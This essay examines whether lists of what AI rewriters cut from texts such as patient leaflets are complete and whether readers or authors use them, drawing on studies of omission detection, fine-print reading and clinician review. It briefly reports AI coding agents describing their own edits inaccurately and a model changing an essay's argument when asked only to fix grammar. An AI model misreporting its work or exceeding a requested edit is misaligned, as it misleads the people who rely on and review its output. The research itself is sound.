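Comparing two texts takes much more work when their order differs, because any piece of one might match any piece of the other. Doubling the length of both texts then quadruples the number of comparisons, whereas it only doubles the number when the order is the same and a reader can go down both texts together.

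On the 12 tasks that one pass can solve, the model's average score fell from 0.910 at 2,000 tokens to 0.788 at 32,000 (roughly 1,500 and 24,000 words). On the 10 tasks that need many more comparisons, it fell from 0.851 to 0.511. Both averages include other kinds of tasks, such as retrieving an answer or finding contradictory claims, and the model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The figures are therefore better evidence of how quickly difficulty grows with length than of how well the best current systems would do.

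Many rewriters reorder their material. An editor might sensibly move every warning in the leaflet to the top, or merge the two sentences about dosing. If the rewriter keeps 40 of the longer leaflet's 120 facts, a checker that can't rely on the order may have to consider up to 4,800 pairs of facts. A fact-by-fact pipeline divides this work into checks that each look for only one fact.

### Listing everything is harder than judging one item

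Research on answer keys gives another reason to prefer checking one item at a time. Developers increasingly ask language models to write the lists of acceptable answers that software uses to grade other models' work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models write such lists with how well they judge single answers.

In one experiment, models received a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They either listed all the words that fit the rule or judged each word separately. In the Qwen2.5 family, F1 for judging rose from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.77 in the largest, and F1 for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The largest model was still worse at listing than the smallest was at judging.

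The models did far better, with an F1 of about 0.99, when they could write the rule as a short program and have the computer apply it. Reasoning also helped, reducing GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.259 to 0.008. This suggests that a current model could do tasks like finding missing lines almost perfectly if it had room to reason or could write and run a comparison program.

The same trick may well not work for a paraphrased leaflet. A program can check whether a line is missing from the copy, but judging whether a fact follows from the rewrite requires understanding both texts. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning helped much less reliably where no short rule existed. When models had to write tests for computer programs from a prose description, reasoning narrowed the gap for one of Anthropic's Opus models without closing it, and didn't help GPT-5.1.

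Having a second model review the list may not help much either. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, reviewing models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Subtracting false alarms on sound keys lowers the ratio to a little over three to one (0.30 for inclusions against 0.09 for omissions), but the omission score is then so low that the models' real success at finding omissions might have been zero.

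Omissions, the errors that matter most, may also be the most common. Among 43,227 scored items from a system in use, omissions in the answer keys outnumbered wrong inclusions by ten to one, although that count relies on a judge's verdicts rather than a known set of right answers.

Reviewing a list of cuts could make it look better without making it more complete. Suppose a list wrongly says "once a day" was cut and fails to mention that potassium was. A second model reviewing the list can find "once a day" in the rewrite and remove that entry, but nothing in the list would prompt it to check for potassium. The revised list would have higher precision but the same recall, and a patient would have more reason to trust it.

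### Facts missing from clinical notes

The clinical-notes study by Fox and colleagues is a test closer to everyday use. Fox works at Composo, the evaluation company that carried out the study, but the team has released the benchmark, the prompts and the models' judgements, so outsiders can check the results.

The judges in this study (models that look for errors) compared a note with a transcript, which is harder than comparing two versions of one text. People in a consultation wander off the subject and state a fact over several turns, and a good note leaves out some of what they said. A list of cuts for a leaflet is therefore probably more achievable than it looks from these results.

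Fox and colleagues had hoped to use clinician-written notes from two public collections as the right answers, but all 98 notes they audited differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. In one collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. So the team listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes, and made 500 pairs, each with one sound note and one containing a single planted error. They tested the judges on 495 of the pairs. The flawed note lacked a fact in 293 of these and contained something added or altered in the other 202.

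Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact from a note, 55 failed, mostly because the note still contained the fact somewhere or no longer read naturally.

In the easier of two tests, the judge assessed both notes in a pair, and the researchers counted how often it rated the flawed one worse. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.50. They tried eight simple judges, all built on one GPT-family model, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the answer was a verdict or a score, and whether the model answered once or eight times. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

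Two of the designs showed a similar gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring about 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, so the weakness is less likely to be limited to one company's models. These results are also stronger evidence than the Harry Potter lines, because an altered dose stands out less in a clinical note than a line about a wizard does in a poem. Doctors may not share the weakness. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physician reviewers caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

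### From comparing twins to checking one note

A working system never has a sound version of the same note for comparison, so the harder test showed the judge one note at a time and checked whether the judge flagged it.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Basic fact check, flag if anything is not fully covered | 99.0% | 98.7% |
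| Pipeline, flag if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single optimised prompt, flag if the score is below 10 out of 10 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The best simple judge flagged flawed notes hardly more often than sound ones. The basic fact check, by contrast, drew about 62 facts from each transcript and flagged nearly every note, because no real note contains all of them.

The pipeline and the optimised prompt both list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. An automatic optimiser wrote the prompt and had no instruction to use that procedure. Both methods did better on omissions that the benchmark graded as critical, with the pipeline flagging 39.7% and the prompt 58.9%. Of the 57 notes that repeated the missing fact elsewhere, the prompt flagged only four and the pipeline none.

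The prompt catches more omissions than the pipeline and costs about a tenth as much, at $0.046 a note against $0.45. But its flag is only a number below 10. Only the pipeline produces something like a list of cuts, because it names the missing fact.

The list of facts explains only part of the pipeline's advantage. When Fox and colleagues gave a simple judge the same kind of list but still asked for one overall score, its result on paired omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate verdict on each fact, the result rose to 0.786. An overall score changes little when one of 38 facts is missing, even if that fact is an allergy.

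The pipeline extracts facts from the transcript, much as the benchmark's makers did, so it may be good mainly at recovering its own makers' facts. The basic fact check partly answers this objection, because it used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts and still ranked pairs about as well as the pipeline. On ten notes where the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, a physician who didn't know which verdict was whose sided with the pipeline every time, but that physician was one of the study's authors. Independent clinicians haven't yet judged the omissions themselves, which Fox and colleagues acknowledge is the main open question about their results.

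### When no flag appears

The two error rates are easier to interpret with numbers of notes. Suppose a clinic has 200 notes, and half of them lack an important fact:

| | Flagged, with an omission | Flagged, sound | Unflagged, with an omission | Unflagged, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 25 | 3 | 75 | 97 |
| Optimised prompt | 37 | 6 | 63 | 94 |

About nine in ten of the pipeline's flags would be correct. An unflagged note would still have a 44% chance of missing something, or 40% for the optimised prompt, compared with 50% before the check. Such a system can help find some omissions but does little to confirm that a note has none.

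If a list of cuts doesn't mention potassium, a patient is likely to conclude that the original leaflet had no potassium warning, which these figures don't support. The second premise of the argument for visible deletion, that the record includes the cuts that matter to the reader, is weakest here.

A list could be more complete if its maker tolerated more false alarms. When the pipeline flagged missing facts of middling importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 35.7% of the sound ones. Fox and colleagues consider that useless in a clinic, where a doctor would have to reread about a third of all sound notes. False alarms do less harm in a list of cuts. Many of them concern facts that a concise note had legitimately left out, and a list of cuts should include legitimate cuts too, such as the van driver's storage temperature.

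The thresholds also depend heavily on the material. Fox and colleagues tried both methods on 261 notes written by three commercial AI products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those that a panel of checkers had cleared. The prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. Some of the cleared notes probably had omissions that the panel missed, so the true false-alarm rates may be lower. After the researchers reset the prompt's threshold for these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the cleared ones.

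The pipeline did better at wording its flags. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those it identified the fact that the panel had found missing. The second figure is rough because the facts were matched by shared words, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants specific lists.

### How far models agree on severity

The pipeline's rule depends on knowing which facts are critical, and models agree little on that without written criteria. Two models that graded the same details without them had a kappa of 0.177, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. With a written rubric, two models reached 0.662.

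The rubric can't account for all of the improvement because, as Fox and colleagues note, the two comparisons used different graders and items. The first used successive models from one family on 171 items, and the second used models from two families on 683 items. The rubric also made the models grade more severely.

People applied the rubric fairly consistently. On two sets of findings from a companion study, a clinician from outside the team and one of the authors matched the existing grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade off. The pipeline's own grades were less convincing. When the physician author re-graded ten facts that it had flagged as critical, he at first agreed on only one, then on six after looking at the context. He considered all ten clinically material.

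This gives some support to ranking cuts by a published rule about harm, since a rule seems to make the order more repeatable. But two models could agree perfectly and still both grade the van driver's storage temperature as peripheral.

### The rewriter's own list, and changes that aren't cuts

None of these experiments had a model shorten a text and then report what it had cut. A direct test would compare such a report with the losses that careful readers find. The work by Trienes and colleagues comes fairly close, because GPT-4 simplified the medical abstracts and was also one of the systems that listed the losses. But it listed them as an outside annotator would, rather than reporting on its own edits. The mismatched descriptions by AI coding agents are direct evidence about self-reports, but only for programs. Until someone tests self-reports on prose, a rewriter's own list deserves no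 more trust than a second model's.

Even a complete list of deletions would miss most of the damage that the Claude 4.6 models did in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, because they mostly altered content instead of removing it. Models are better at detecting wrong content than missing content, so a second check for altered and added statements should find a good share of this damage. The check needs to be separate because the pipeline's score for how many facts a note covers, which did well on omissions, reached only 0.66 on added or altered content, below all eight simple judges. The optimised prompt reached 0.98 but did not name the error.

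Suppose a rewriter keeps all twelve facts in the leaflet but adds "You can stop once your blood pressure is normal," and the patient stops taking her tablets. A fact-by-fact list of cuts would be empty, and correct, because no fact was removed.

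## Whether readers use what has been kept for them

A list that names the potassium warning helps the man with leg cramps only if he looks at the list, sees that the warning applies to him and stops taking the supplement. These conditions are the last three of the five premises. The closest evidence on them comes from contracts, privacy policies and investment documents, where companies have long made the full text available to customers.

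### How often people open the full text

In ordinary use, almost nobody opens the text that has been kept for them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. A licence is easy to reach online, so Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the work of reading and understanding it.

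Making the terms easier to find doesn't seem to help much. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) also studied software shoppers and found that more prominent disclosure made almost no difference to how many read the licence.

Patients have more at stake than people buying software, so more of them might open a list of cuts. But even at ten times the software buyers' rate, at least 98 patients in 100 would not open it.

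### Removing the click

People open far more text when they have something to gain. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports six randomised online experiments with 7,953 people in the UK. The team, which tests policies for governments, ran them in 2018 using invented companies. Participants knew they would be asked questions afterwards and earned roughly 10p for each correct answer.

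One experiment invited 1,832 people to read a shop's privacy policy. With an ordinary invitation, 16% opened it, roughly a hundred times the rate among software shoppers. About 33% opened it when the invitation included the tag "5 min read", and 23% did when they were told it was their last chance to read the policy and the button was circled in red. A longer time estimate might still put people off.

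Getting more people to open the policy didn't bring a matching gain in comprehension. Scores rose by 13.7% with the five-minute tag but by 22.0% with an invitation that used the person's first name, which hardly affected whether people opened the policy. The team couldn't explain this. Scores differed even among people who never opened the policy, so chance may partly explain the result.

The other five experiments measured comprehension as their main outcome:

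| Text | Change to the page | Correct answers, compared with the control page |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes shop's terms | Full terms in a scrollable box | +26.3% |
| Clothes shop's terms | Four key terms with icons | +33.9% |
| Clothes shop's terms | Four key terms as questions and answers | +36.0% |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Short notes that appear as people fill in a form | +8.9% |
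| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Key points with icons | +6.8% |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Key points under headings that open on a click | −4.2% (not significant) |
| Social network's privacy policy | Icons throughout | −7.7% |
| Social network's privacy policy | Examples about a character called Sam, or boxes for opting out | No significant change |
| Mobile phone contract | Half the length, alone or with emoji or a summary table | No significant change |
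| Room-sharing terms | Simpler wording, worked examples or a slider | No significant change |

In the clothes shop, the control page linked to the terms, and the other version showed the same terms on the page in a scrollable box. Nothing else differed, so the gain must have come from people not having to click. Some people who would never have followed the link evidently read at least part of the terms when they were on the page.

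The box scored lower overall than the two summaries, but it did best on the questions that the summaries didn't cover. On those, it beat the link by 14.8%, while the question-and-answer summary beat the link by 7.7%. So a reader with an unusual concern, such as the van driver, would probably do better with the full text in view than with a summary of four key points. However, the team often used shorter texts than real companies do, and a box holding thousands of words might help much less.

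The price comparison experiment also suggests that readers learn less when they have to click for information. Its control page displayed the policy's key points in a plain paragraph. Another version put seven key points under headings, so people had to click seven times to read them all. They scored 8.2% lower on questions about those points than people who saw the control page, though this result was only weakly significant. Folding a list of cuts could have the same effect. If the temperature limit is hidden under "Storing your tablets (3)", some patients who would have noticed it in passing won't click to find it.

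Better headings may reduce the skipping. In *Designing for Understanding*, Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) tracked the eye movements of 48 people, mainly university students, as they read a 2,000-word privacy policy. Readers jumped around most when they saw only section titles, and skipped fewer sections when each title came with a one-sentence preview. Comprehension averaged 63% and did not differ significantly between layouts, but the roughly 16 people per layout may have been too few to detect a modest difference. People who looked at the text longer tended to answer more questions correctly.

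### What a summary does to the rest of the text

The summary table for the mobile phone contract raised scores by 7.3% on the five questions it answered and lowered them by 6.9% on the three it didn't, so the overall score hardly changed. People seem to have read the table and paid less attention to the terms below it.

The clothes shop's summaries did not have this drawback. The Behavioural Insights Team notes that the phone contract was among its more complicated texts, which may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that the shop's other terms were behind a link, while the phone contract's full terms were already on the page, so the shop's summaries probably had less reading to replace.

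Cutting the contract from 1,440 words to 700 also left comprehension about the same, at roughly 4.5 correct answers out of eight. This is a point in favour of shortening, because the short version takes about three minutes to read instead of five and a half. But people who read the short version felt more confident that they understood the terms, which could discourage a patient from checking what a short leaflet leaves out.

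Simpler wording had no overall effect on the room-sharing terms, but it raised scores by 16.9% among the 599 people with no qualification above GCSE, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. The team ran this analysis after seeing the main results and advises caution, because the differences disappear if the group includes people with A-levels, the next level up. If the effect is real, the people who gain most from a simplified leaflet may also find it hardest to read what was cut.

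### When people do open the original

A link to the full text may not help even people who use it. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026) analysed answers from 454 people who had each seen OpenAI's or TikTok's privacy policy in one of five formats. One was an interactive label, a table that showed which types of data the company collected and who received them. Hovering over a cell brought up the policy's own words. Another was the same label with a link to the full policy underneath.

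People who had only the label answered an estimated 78.1% of the true-or-false questions correctly. People who also had the link to the full policy answered an estimated 75.6% correctly, even though 90% of them opened the policy at least once. Méndez and Such suggest that the link drew people away from the table, which was quicker to use, and made them switch between pages.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Both groups took about 280 seconds over the questions, and the researchers did not test the labels against each other. It is safer to conclude that the link brought no measurable benefit. The label alone also gave readers the relevant passages of the original, so the experiment doesn't show that they don't need the source. It suggests that the best place for an original sentence is beside the entry it supports, though one participant who disliked hovering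 said the format "felt like it was trying to hide things".

The 90% opening rate came from participants who had to spend at least 90 seconds with the policy and could consult it while they answered. The Behavioural Insights Team's participants expected questions, and 16% of them opened the policy without further encouragement. Software shoppers had no questions to answer, and fewer than 1% opened the full text. The three settings differ in many ways, but people seem to open a full text mainly when they have a question.

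### Slowing readers down

A designer can make readers slow down when they otherwise wouldn't. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 293 parents one of six versions of the privacy policy for a children's learning website. In the versions that used slides or single-section pages, each slide or page stayed on screen for at least five seconds. The parents then took a six-question quiz from memory and needed five correct answers to pass.

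| Version of the policy | Median reading time | Passed at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 8 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlights with explanations | 39 seconds | 20.8% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 70 seconds | 41.7% |
| Highlights, one section per page | 55 seconds | 30.6% |
| Highlights with explanations, one section per page | 51 seconds | 14.5% |

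Parents who saw the slides did best, but most of them still failed. The slides recapped the key terms as questions and answers, which may have helped parents practice for the quiz. The evidence that friction works is also weaker than it looks in the table. Average scores did not differ significantly between versions, and after correction for multiple comparisons, the only reliable difference in pass rates was between the slides and the version that came last.

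In three versions, parents who failed learned which questions they had got wrong, reviewed the policy and tried again. Of the 113 who tried again, 29 passed, so making people reread a text helps some of them. It also annoys some. In the last version in the table, 43.6% said the time felt like a burden, compared with 17.4% for plain text.

Parents were poor judges of their own reading. Half of those who saw the plain text spent 10 seconds or less on it. Parents in that group agreed in 81.5% of their responses when asked whether they had fully read the policy and whether they understood its terms.

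### Acting on what they read

Readers who open the text and understand it may still make the same decision. In three of the six versions, parents could consent to the policy whatever their quiz score, and 97.3% of those who failed consented. Ma and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that a click is poor evidence of understanding. But the figures in the paper imply that 31 of the 32 parents who passed in those versions also consented. Understanding the policy made almost no difference to the decision, perhaps because the terms were acceptable or because the website was part of an experiment.

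Similarly, in Marotta-Wurgler's research on real software purchases, the few shoppers who read the licence were equally likely to buy whether its terms were balanced or one-sided.

Investment documents allow a test with a clearer right answer. In the United States, a mutual fund may send investors a "Summary Prospectus" of two to four pages instead of the long statutory prospectus. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2009) had Harvard staff choose a portfolio of share funds and a portfolio of bond funds, using either the summary or the statutory prospectuses.

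A shorter disclosure document had no detectable effect on people's mutual fund choices, but it reduced the time they spent, according to *Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, NBER's digest of a study it issued.

With both documents, people failed to avoid sales loads (commissions on buying or selling a fund), even when the investment would last only one month, leaving little time to earn the commission back. Beshears and colleagues conclude that people were confused about loads, overlooked them, or expected their funds to do extraordinarily well. In the last case, they would have had to expect an annualised log return 24 percentage points above that of the portfolio with the lowest loads.

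The drug facts box did better, since more than twice as many readers chose the more effective heartburn drug. This is possibly because a reader can see at once what a better chance of relief is worth, whereas the cost of a sales load depends on how long the investor keeps the fund. By this standard, the blood-pressure leaflet should be an easy case, because "No potassium supplements" states what to do and the man with leg cramps doesn't have to calculate anything.

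### The kidney test nobody asks about

The objection from unknown unknowns is that a list of cuts helps readers who do not know what they are missing only if each item explains why it might matter. A patient who has never heard that a blood-pressure tablet may require a kidney test has no reason to check the list for one, and may not realise that an entry such as "monitoring requirements" refers to it.

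Ma and colleagues' quiz offers some indirect support. The hardest question in every version was about arbitration, a way of settling disputes outside court. Only 32.4% answered it correctly at first, and 68.5% of those who got it wrong and took the quiz again made the same mistake. Parents probably didn't expect a children's privacy policy to deal with lawsuits. But the study wasn't designed to test this, and the question may simply have been difficult.

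Adding a reason to every item would make the list much longer. For the invented leaflet with 80 missing facts, a three-word label and an eight-word reason for each would take 880 words, more than the missing text itself, so the list-maker would have to choose which cuts deserve a reason. The original may not give the reason either. The leaflet says only that patients need a kidney test after two weeks, so someone with medical knowledge would have to explain why.

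Explanations also had mixed results. In the room-sharing experiment, worked examples raised scores by 9.6% on the four questions they covered. In the social network experiment, stories about how the policy would affect Sam made no significant difference. The explanatory notes in Ma and colleagues' study brought no clear improvement at the first attempt.

People can follow an instruction without knowing the reason for it. A patient who reads "Have a kidney test after two weeks" can book one, and the word "potassium" is enough for the man with cramps. The objection is therefore strongest against entries that name only a topic, and against technical details such as "acute/chronic", which don't help a lay reader decide what to do.

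### Does it matter if few people look?

Defenders of visible deletion can reply that a few expert readers may protect everyone else. Economists make a similar argument about contracts, called the *informed-minority hypothesis*. In a competitive market, a minority of buyers who care about the terms is enough to stop sellers from using bad ones. Bakos and colleagues concluded in a 2009 version of their paper that their results cast doubt on this mechanism, because so few shoppers read the terms.

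Expert checking of a leaflet doesn't depend on a market, though, since one pharmacist can get a warning restored for everybody. But waiting for a pharmacist to find the list by chance would be unwise. If 10,000 patients received the rewrite and one in 1,000 opened the list, only ten people would see it, and perhaps none would be a pharmacist. A clinic could instead ask a pharmacist to check each list before patients receive the leaflet. She would probably catch the missing potassium and kidney test, but might well approve leaving out the storage temperature.

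Readers can also come back to the full text later. Bakos and colleagues tracked potential buyers, so we can learn little from their figures about customers who open a licence when something goes wrong. A patient who feels dizzy in the second week can look up how common this is in the full leaflet, a question she didn't have at the pharmacy. Timing does seem to matter. On the price comparison site, the notes that appeared as people filled in the form even raised scores by 10.0% on terms the notes didn't mention. The Behavioural Insights Team suspects that the notes made people read more carefully. But later access works only for facts that some event brings to mind, and a patient won't go back to the leaflet to look for a kidney test she has never heard of.

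The third reply is that access is worth having even if people rarely use it. Keeping the original online costs little, and a single patient who finds the potassium warning in time may avoid serious harm. This is a good reason to keep the full text, but it doesn't show that readers now decide what is important, because the rewriter still decides for everyone who never looks at the original.

### The chance that a cut reaches its reader

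For an important cut to reach a patient through a list, the list has to name it. The patient then has to see the list, open the relevant entry and understand what it says. The overall chance is the product of the four separate chances, each calculated only for cases that got through the step before:

chance of reaching the reader = listed × seen × opened × understood

Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a different shortened leaflet, and each leaflet lacks one fact that matters to its reader. All the percentages in this table are invented:

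| Step | Chance, given the step before | Patients remaining | Patients reached if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list names the fact | 60% | 600 | 60 |
| The patient sees the list | 50% | 300 | 72 |
| The patient opens the entry | 20% | 60 | 180 |
| The patient understands it | 60% | 36 | 60 |

Only 36 patients, or 3.6%, get the fact. A perfect list would raise that to 60, while having everyone who saw the list open the entry would raise it to 180. Opening the entry limits the result most because it is the least likely step, so its chance has the most room to rise.

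The true figure could be much lower. The rate among software shoppers, one or two in 1,000, combines seeing and opening. If we use 1.5 in 1,000 for those two steps and keep the invented chances for the others, about one patient in 1,850 would get the fact.

Getting more readers to open the entry can also lower the share of those readers who understand it, because people who need a nudge to open a text may read it less carefully. Doubling the share who open it, as the five-minute tag did for the privacy policy, would double the number who understand it only if the extra readers understood it as well as the others did.

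The limiting step also depends on the reader. A pharmacist whose job is to check the list will see it, open every entry and understand nearly all of them. Her chance of finding the missing fact is then close to 60%, and only a more complete list could raise it much.

For patients, the best improvement may be to remove the weakest step, as the scrollable box did. If the entry itself reads "No potassium supplements", nobody has to open anything, and the invented figures give 180 patients instead of 36. The weakest remaining step is then seeing the list, which only 50% do, so the pharmacy should print it directly under the rewrite, where the man with leg cramps will reach it as he finishes reading.

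## Whether authors regain the decision

If a drug's manufacturer sees the list of cuts before patients get the rewrite, it can restore a warning about potassium, and a patient with leg cramps won't need the list to find it. Whether the manufacturer sees the list first depends mainly on who asked for the rewrite.

When a manufacturer requests a rewrite of its patient leaflet, a writer on its staff can check the list of cuts against the draft and restore a sentence before publishing. The manufacturer has no such chance if a patient pastes the leaflet into a chatbot or selects a passage with a feature such as Google's Simplify. The rewrite and any list of cuts go to the patient, and the manufacturer never learns that the rewrite exists. The patient can restore a missing warning for himself, but the next patient's rewrite may drop it again.

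The pharmacy's rewrite falls in between. The pharmacy can correct it for all its customers, but the manufacturer, which knows the drug best, has a say only if the pharmacy sends it the list of what was cut.

### What an author can see at a glance

The main argument for showing authors the list of cuts is that they know why each sentence is there. The leaflet tells patients to have a kidney test but gives no reason, so a patient may not be able to judge whether cutting that instruction matters. The writer probably can in a few seconds, and her correction reaches every reader.

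Authors need the chance to decide what is cut even when they ask for very little editing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar without changing the content, finish the essay, or expand it. This let them compare each model's revision with the student's own.

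For one measure, the researchers used an embedding model to plot each draft as a point on a flat map and drew an arrow from the first draft to the second. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into a part of the map that contained no human-written essay. The shifts were largest when the models finished or expanded an essay, but the researchers also found worrying shifts after minimal and grammar edits.

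Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and rises as they differ more. For general revisions, the students typically scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku averaged 0.476. The figure for gpt-5-mini was nearly triple the students'.

Neither measure proves that the meaning changed, since replacing "cons" with "drawbacks" affects both. The models asked to correct grammar also received the expert's comments. Some of these were about claims and evidence, which may have led the models to change more than grammar.

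The examples are more convincing. One student argued that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps" and added that America isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The reason now favours the cars, but the conclusion is still against them.

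The student would surely notice this if he saw the two sentences together. A list of deletions might show him only the word "perhaps", because the comparison was reversed rather than deleted.

Authors may also accept changes they don't much like. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. Compared with people who wrote without a model, those who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. The share of essays that were neutral on the question was also 68.9% higher among these heavy users. People chose how much to use the model, so part of the difference may come from who chose to use it heavily.

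### Highlighted changes

Software can mark changes in the text for authors as well as list them. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, tested this with nine eye surgeons in India, who answered 144 common patient questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the model how to change the draft. The third doctor saw additions in green and deletions struck through in red, and could return to earlier versions.

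The doctors gave 134 instructions, and the researchers identified five that the model carried out wrongly. When one doctor asked it to remove the third sentence, it removed the second. When another asked it to remove everything "from eating onwards", it removed two sentences too many. The doctors repeated the instruction more explicitly or went back to the previous version.

Sharma and colleagues credit the highlighting and the option to undo with helping doctors catch these errors quickly. That is plausible, but every doctor who gave instructions had the highlighting, so the study can't show how much it contributed. The five errors also exclude any that both the doctor and the researchers overlooked.

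Each doctor had also just asked for one specific change and knew what the marked text should look like, an advantage the leaflet's author would lack. If the manufacturer asks for a whole leaflet to be rewritten in plain language, nearly every word will be green or red, as in the word diff.

### Finding a gap and judging one

Reviewers without such help miss most errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the objective errors.

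At that rate, the leaflet's author would notice one or two of the six losses. Fox and colleagues also cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors in AI-written clinical notes. If reviewers catch every kind of error equally often, most of the errors they miss will be omissions.

With a list of cuts, the author no longer has to find the missing kidney test and only has to decide whether it matters. This seems to be the best reason to give her a list, even an incomplete one.

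Quick decisions can still be wrong. The physician who graded 24 facts by severity for Fox and colleagues spent about 20 seconds on each, then raised five of the grades to critical after a second look. One of those five facts was that a patient had been coughing a lot, which seemed minor alone but suggested a blood clot in the lung when combined with findings in the patient's calf.

This is only weak evidence against authors, because the physician was judging other people's consultations, and a leaflet's author already knows the context. On the second look, the physician also saw the model's grades and reasons, which may have been persuasive as well as informative.

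### Approving in bulk

The case against author review is that authors will approve long lists without reading them properly. Sharma and colleagues' results give some idea of how often reviewers leave machine-written text alone:

| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | n/a | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time per answer | 52.0 seconds | 27.9 seconds | 46.4 seconds |
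| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | n/a | 50.2 seconds | 85.3 seconds |
| Harmful ratings from other doctors | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Doctors accepted 76% of drafts unchanged when they could edit directly, and 65% when they had to give instructions. These rates are for whole drafts, so they are only a rough guide to how authors would treat separate entries on a list of cuts.

The doctors seem to have read the drafts before accepting them. The averages in the table imply that in direct editing they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, which is long enough to read its roughly 60 words once. Accepting a draft was often reasonable, because other doctors rated the answers from both editing conditions as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the ones written from scratch.

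But one doctor said he read advice he disagreed with and left it in. The draft told patients they could take a head bath after one week. He would have said two, but didn't correct it because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output. A list of cuts can ensure that an author sees a bad cut, but she may still not reverse it.

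Doctors intervene more in other settings. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. This may be because each reply has to fit a particular patient, whereas the cataract questions were general. A leaflet is also general, so its author may behave more like the eye surgeons.

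Clinicians also report checking only part of what AI drafting tools write. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey about AI-drafted clinical documents, the mean verification rate was 70%, although most users had seen clinically relevant errors. Users who had seen errors checked more completely, and those who trusted the tools more checked less completely. The survey can't show whether partial checking is careless or sensible, since experienced users may concentrate on the passages where they expect mistakes. Selective checking works less well for omissions, because an author who rereads only the risky passages of a rewrite won't notice that a sentence was removed.

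Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, offer an explanation for weak review. Writing a clinical note forces a doctor to gather information and rank it by importance, while reading a fluent draft requires neither and invites quick acceptance. Their article is a commentary about doctors in training and reports no experiment. They point out that review protects patients only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review, and that published studies of AI note-taking tools have mostly measured time and workload rather than whether these conditions are met.

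Careful review can also use up the time the rewriter saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers conclude that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. Similarly, the eye surgeons took about as long to edit a draft directly as to write from scratch, and they took significantly longer when they changed it by giving instructions.

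At 20 seconds an entry, the 80 cuts from the longer leaflet would take about 27 minutes to review. A writer who shortens one leaflet a year might well do that, but one who shortens ten a day would need more than four hours a day and would welcome a way to approve all the cuts without reviewing them.

### Who answers for an approved cut

That button is risky for the author. Sharma and colleagues note that licensed practitioners, not AI systems, are ultimately accountable for medical guidance. If the manufacturer's writer approves 80 cuts at once and a patient comes to harm, the company can hardly reply that a model chose the cuts. "Shifting" the importance judgment to the author can mean that the author makes it, can contest it, or bears the blame for it. Here only the blame has shifted, because the model made the judgment.

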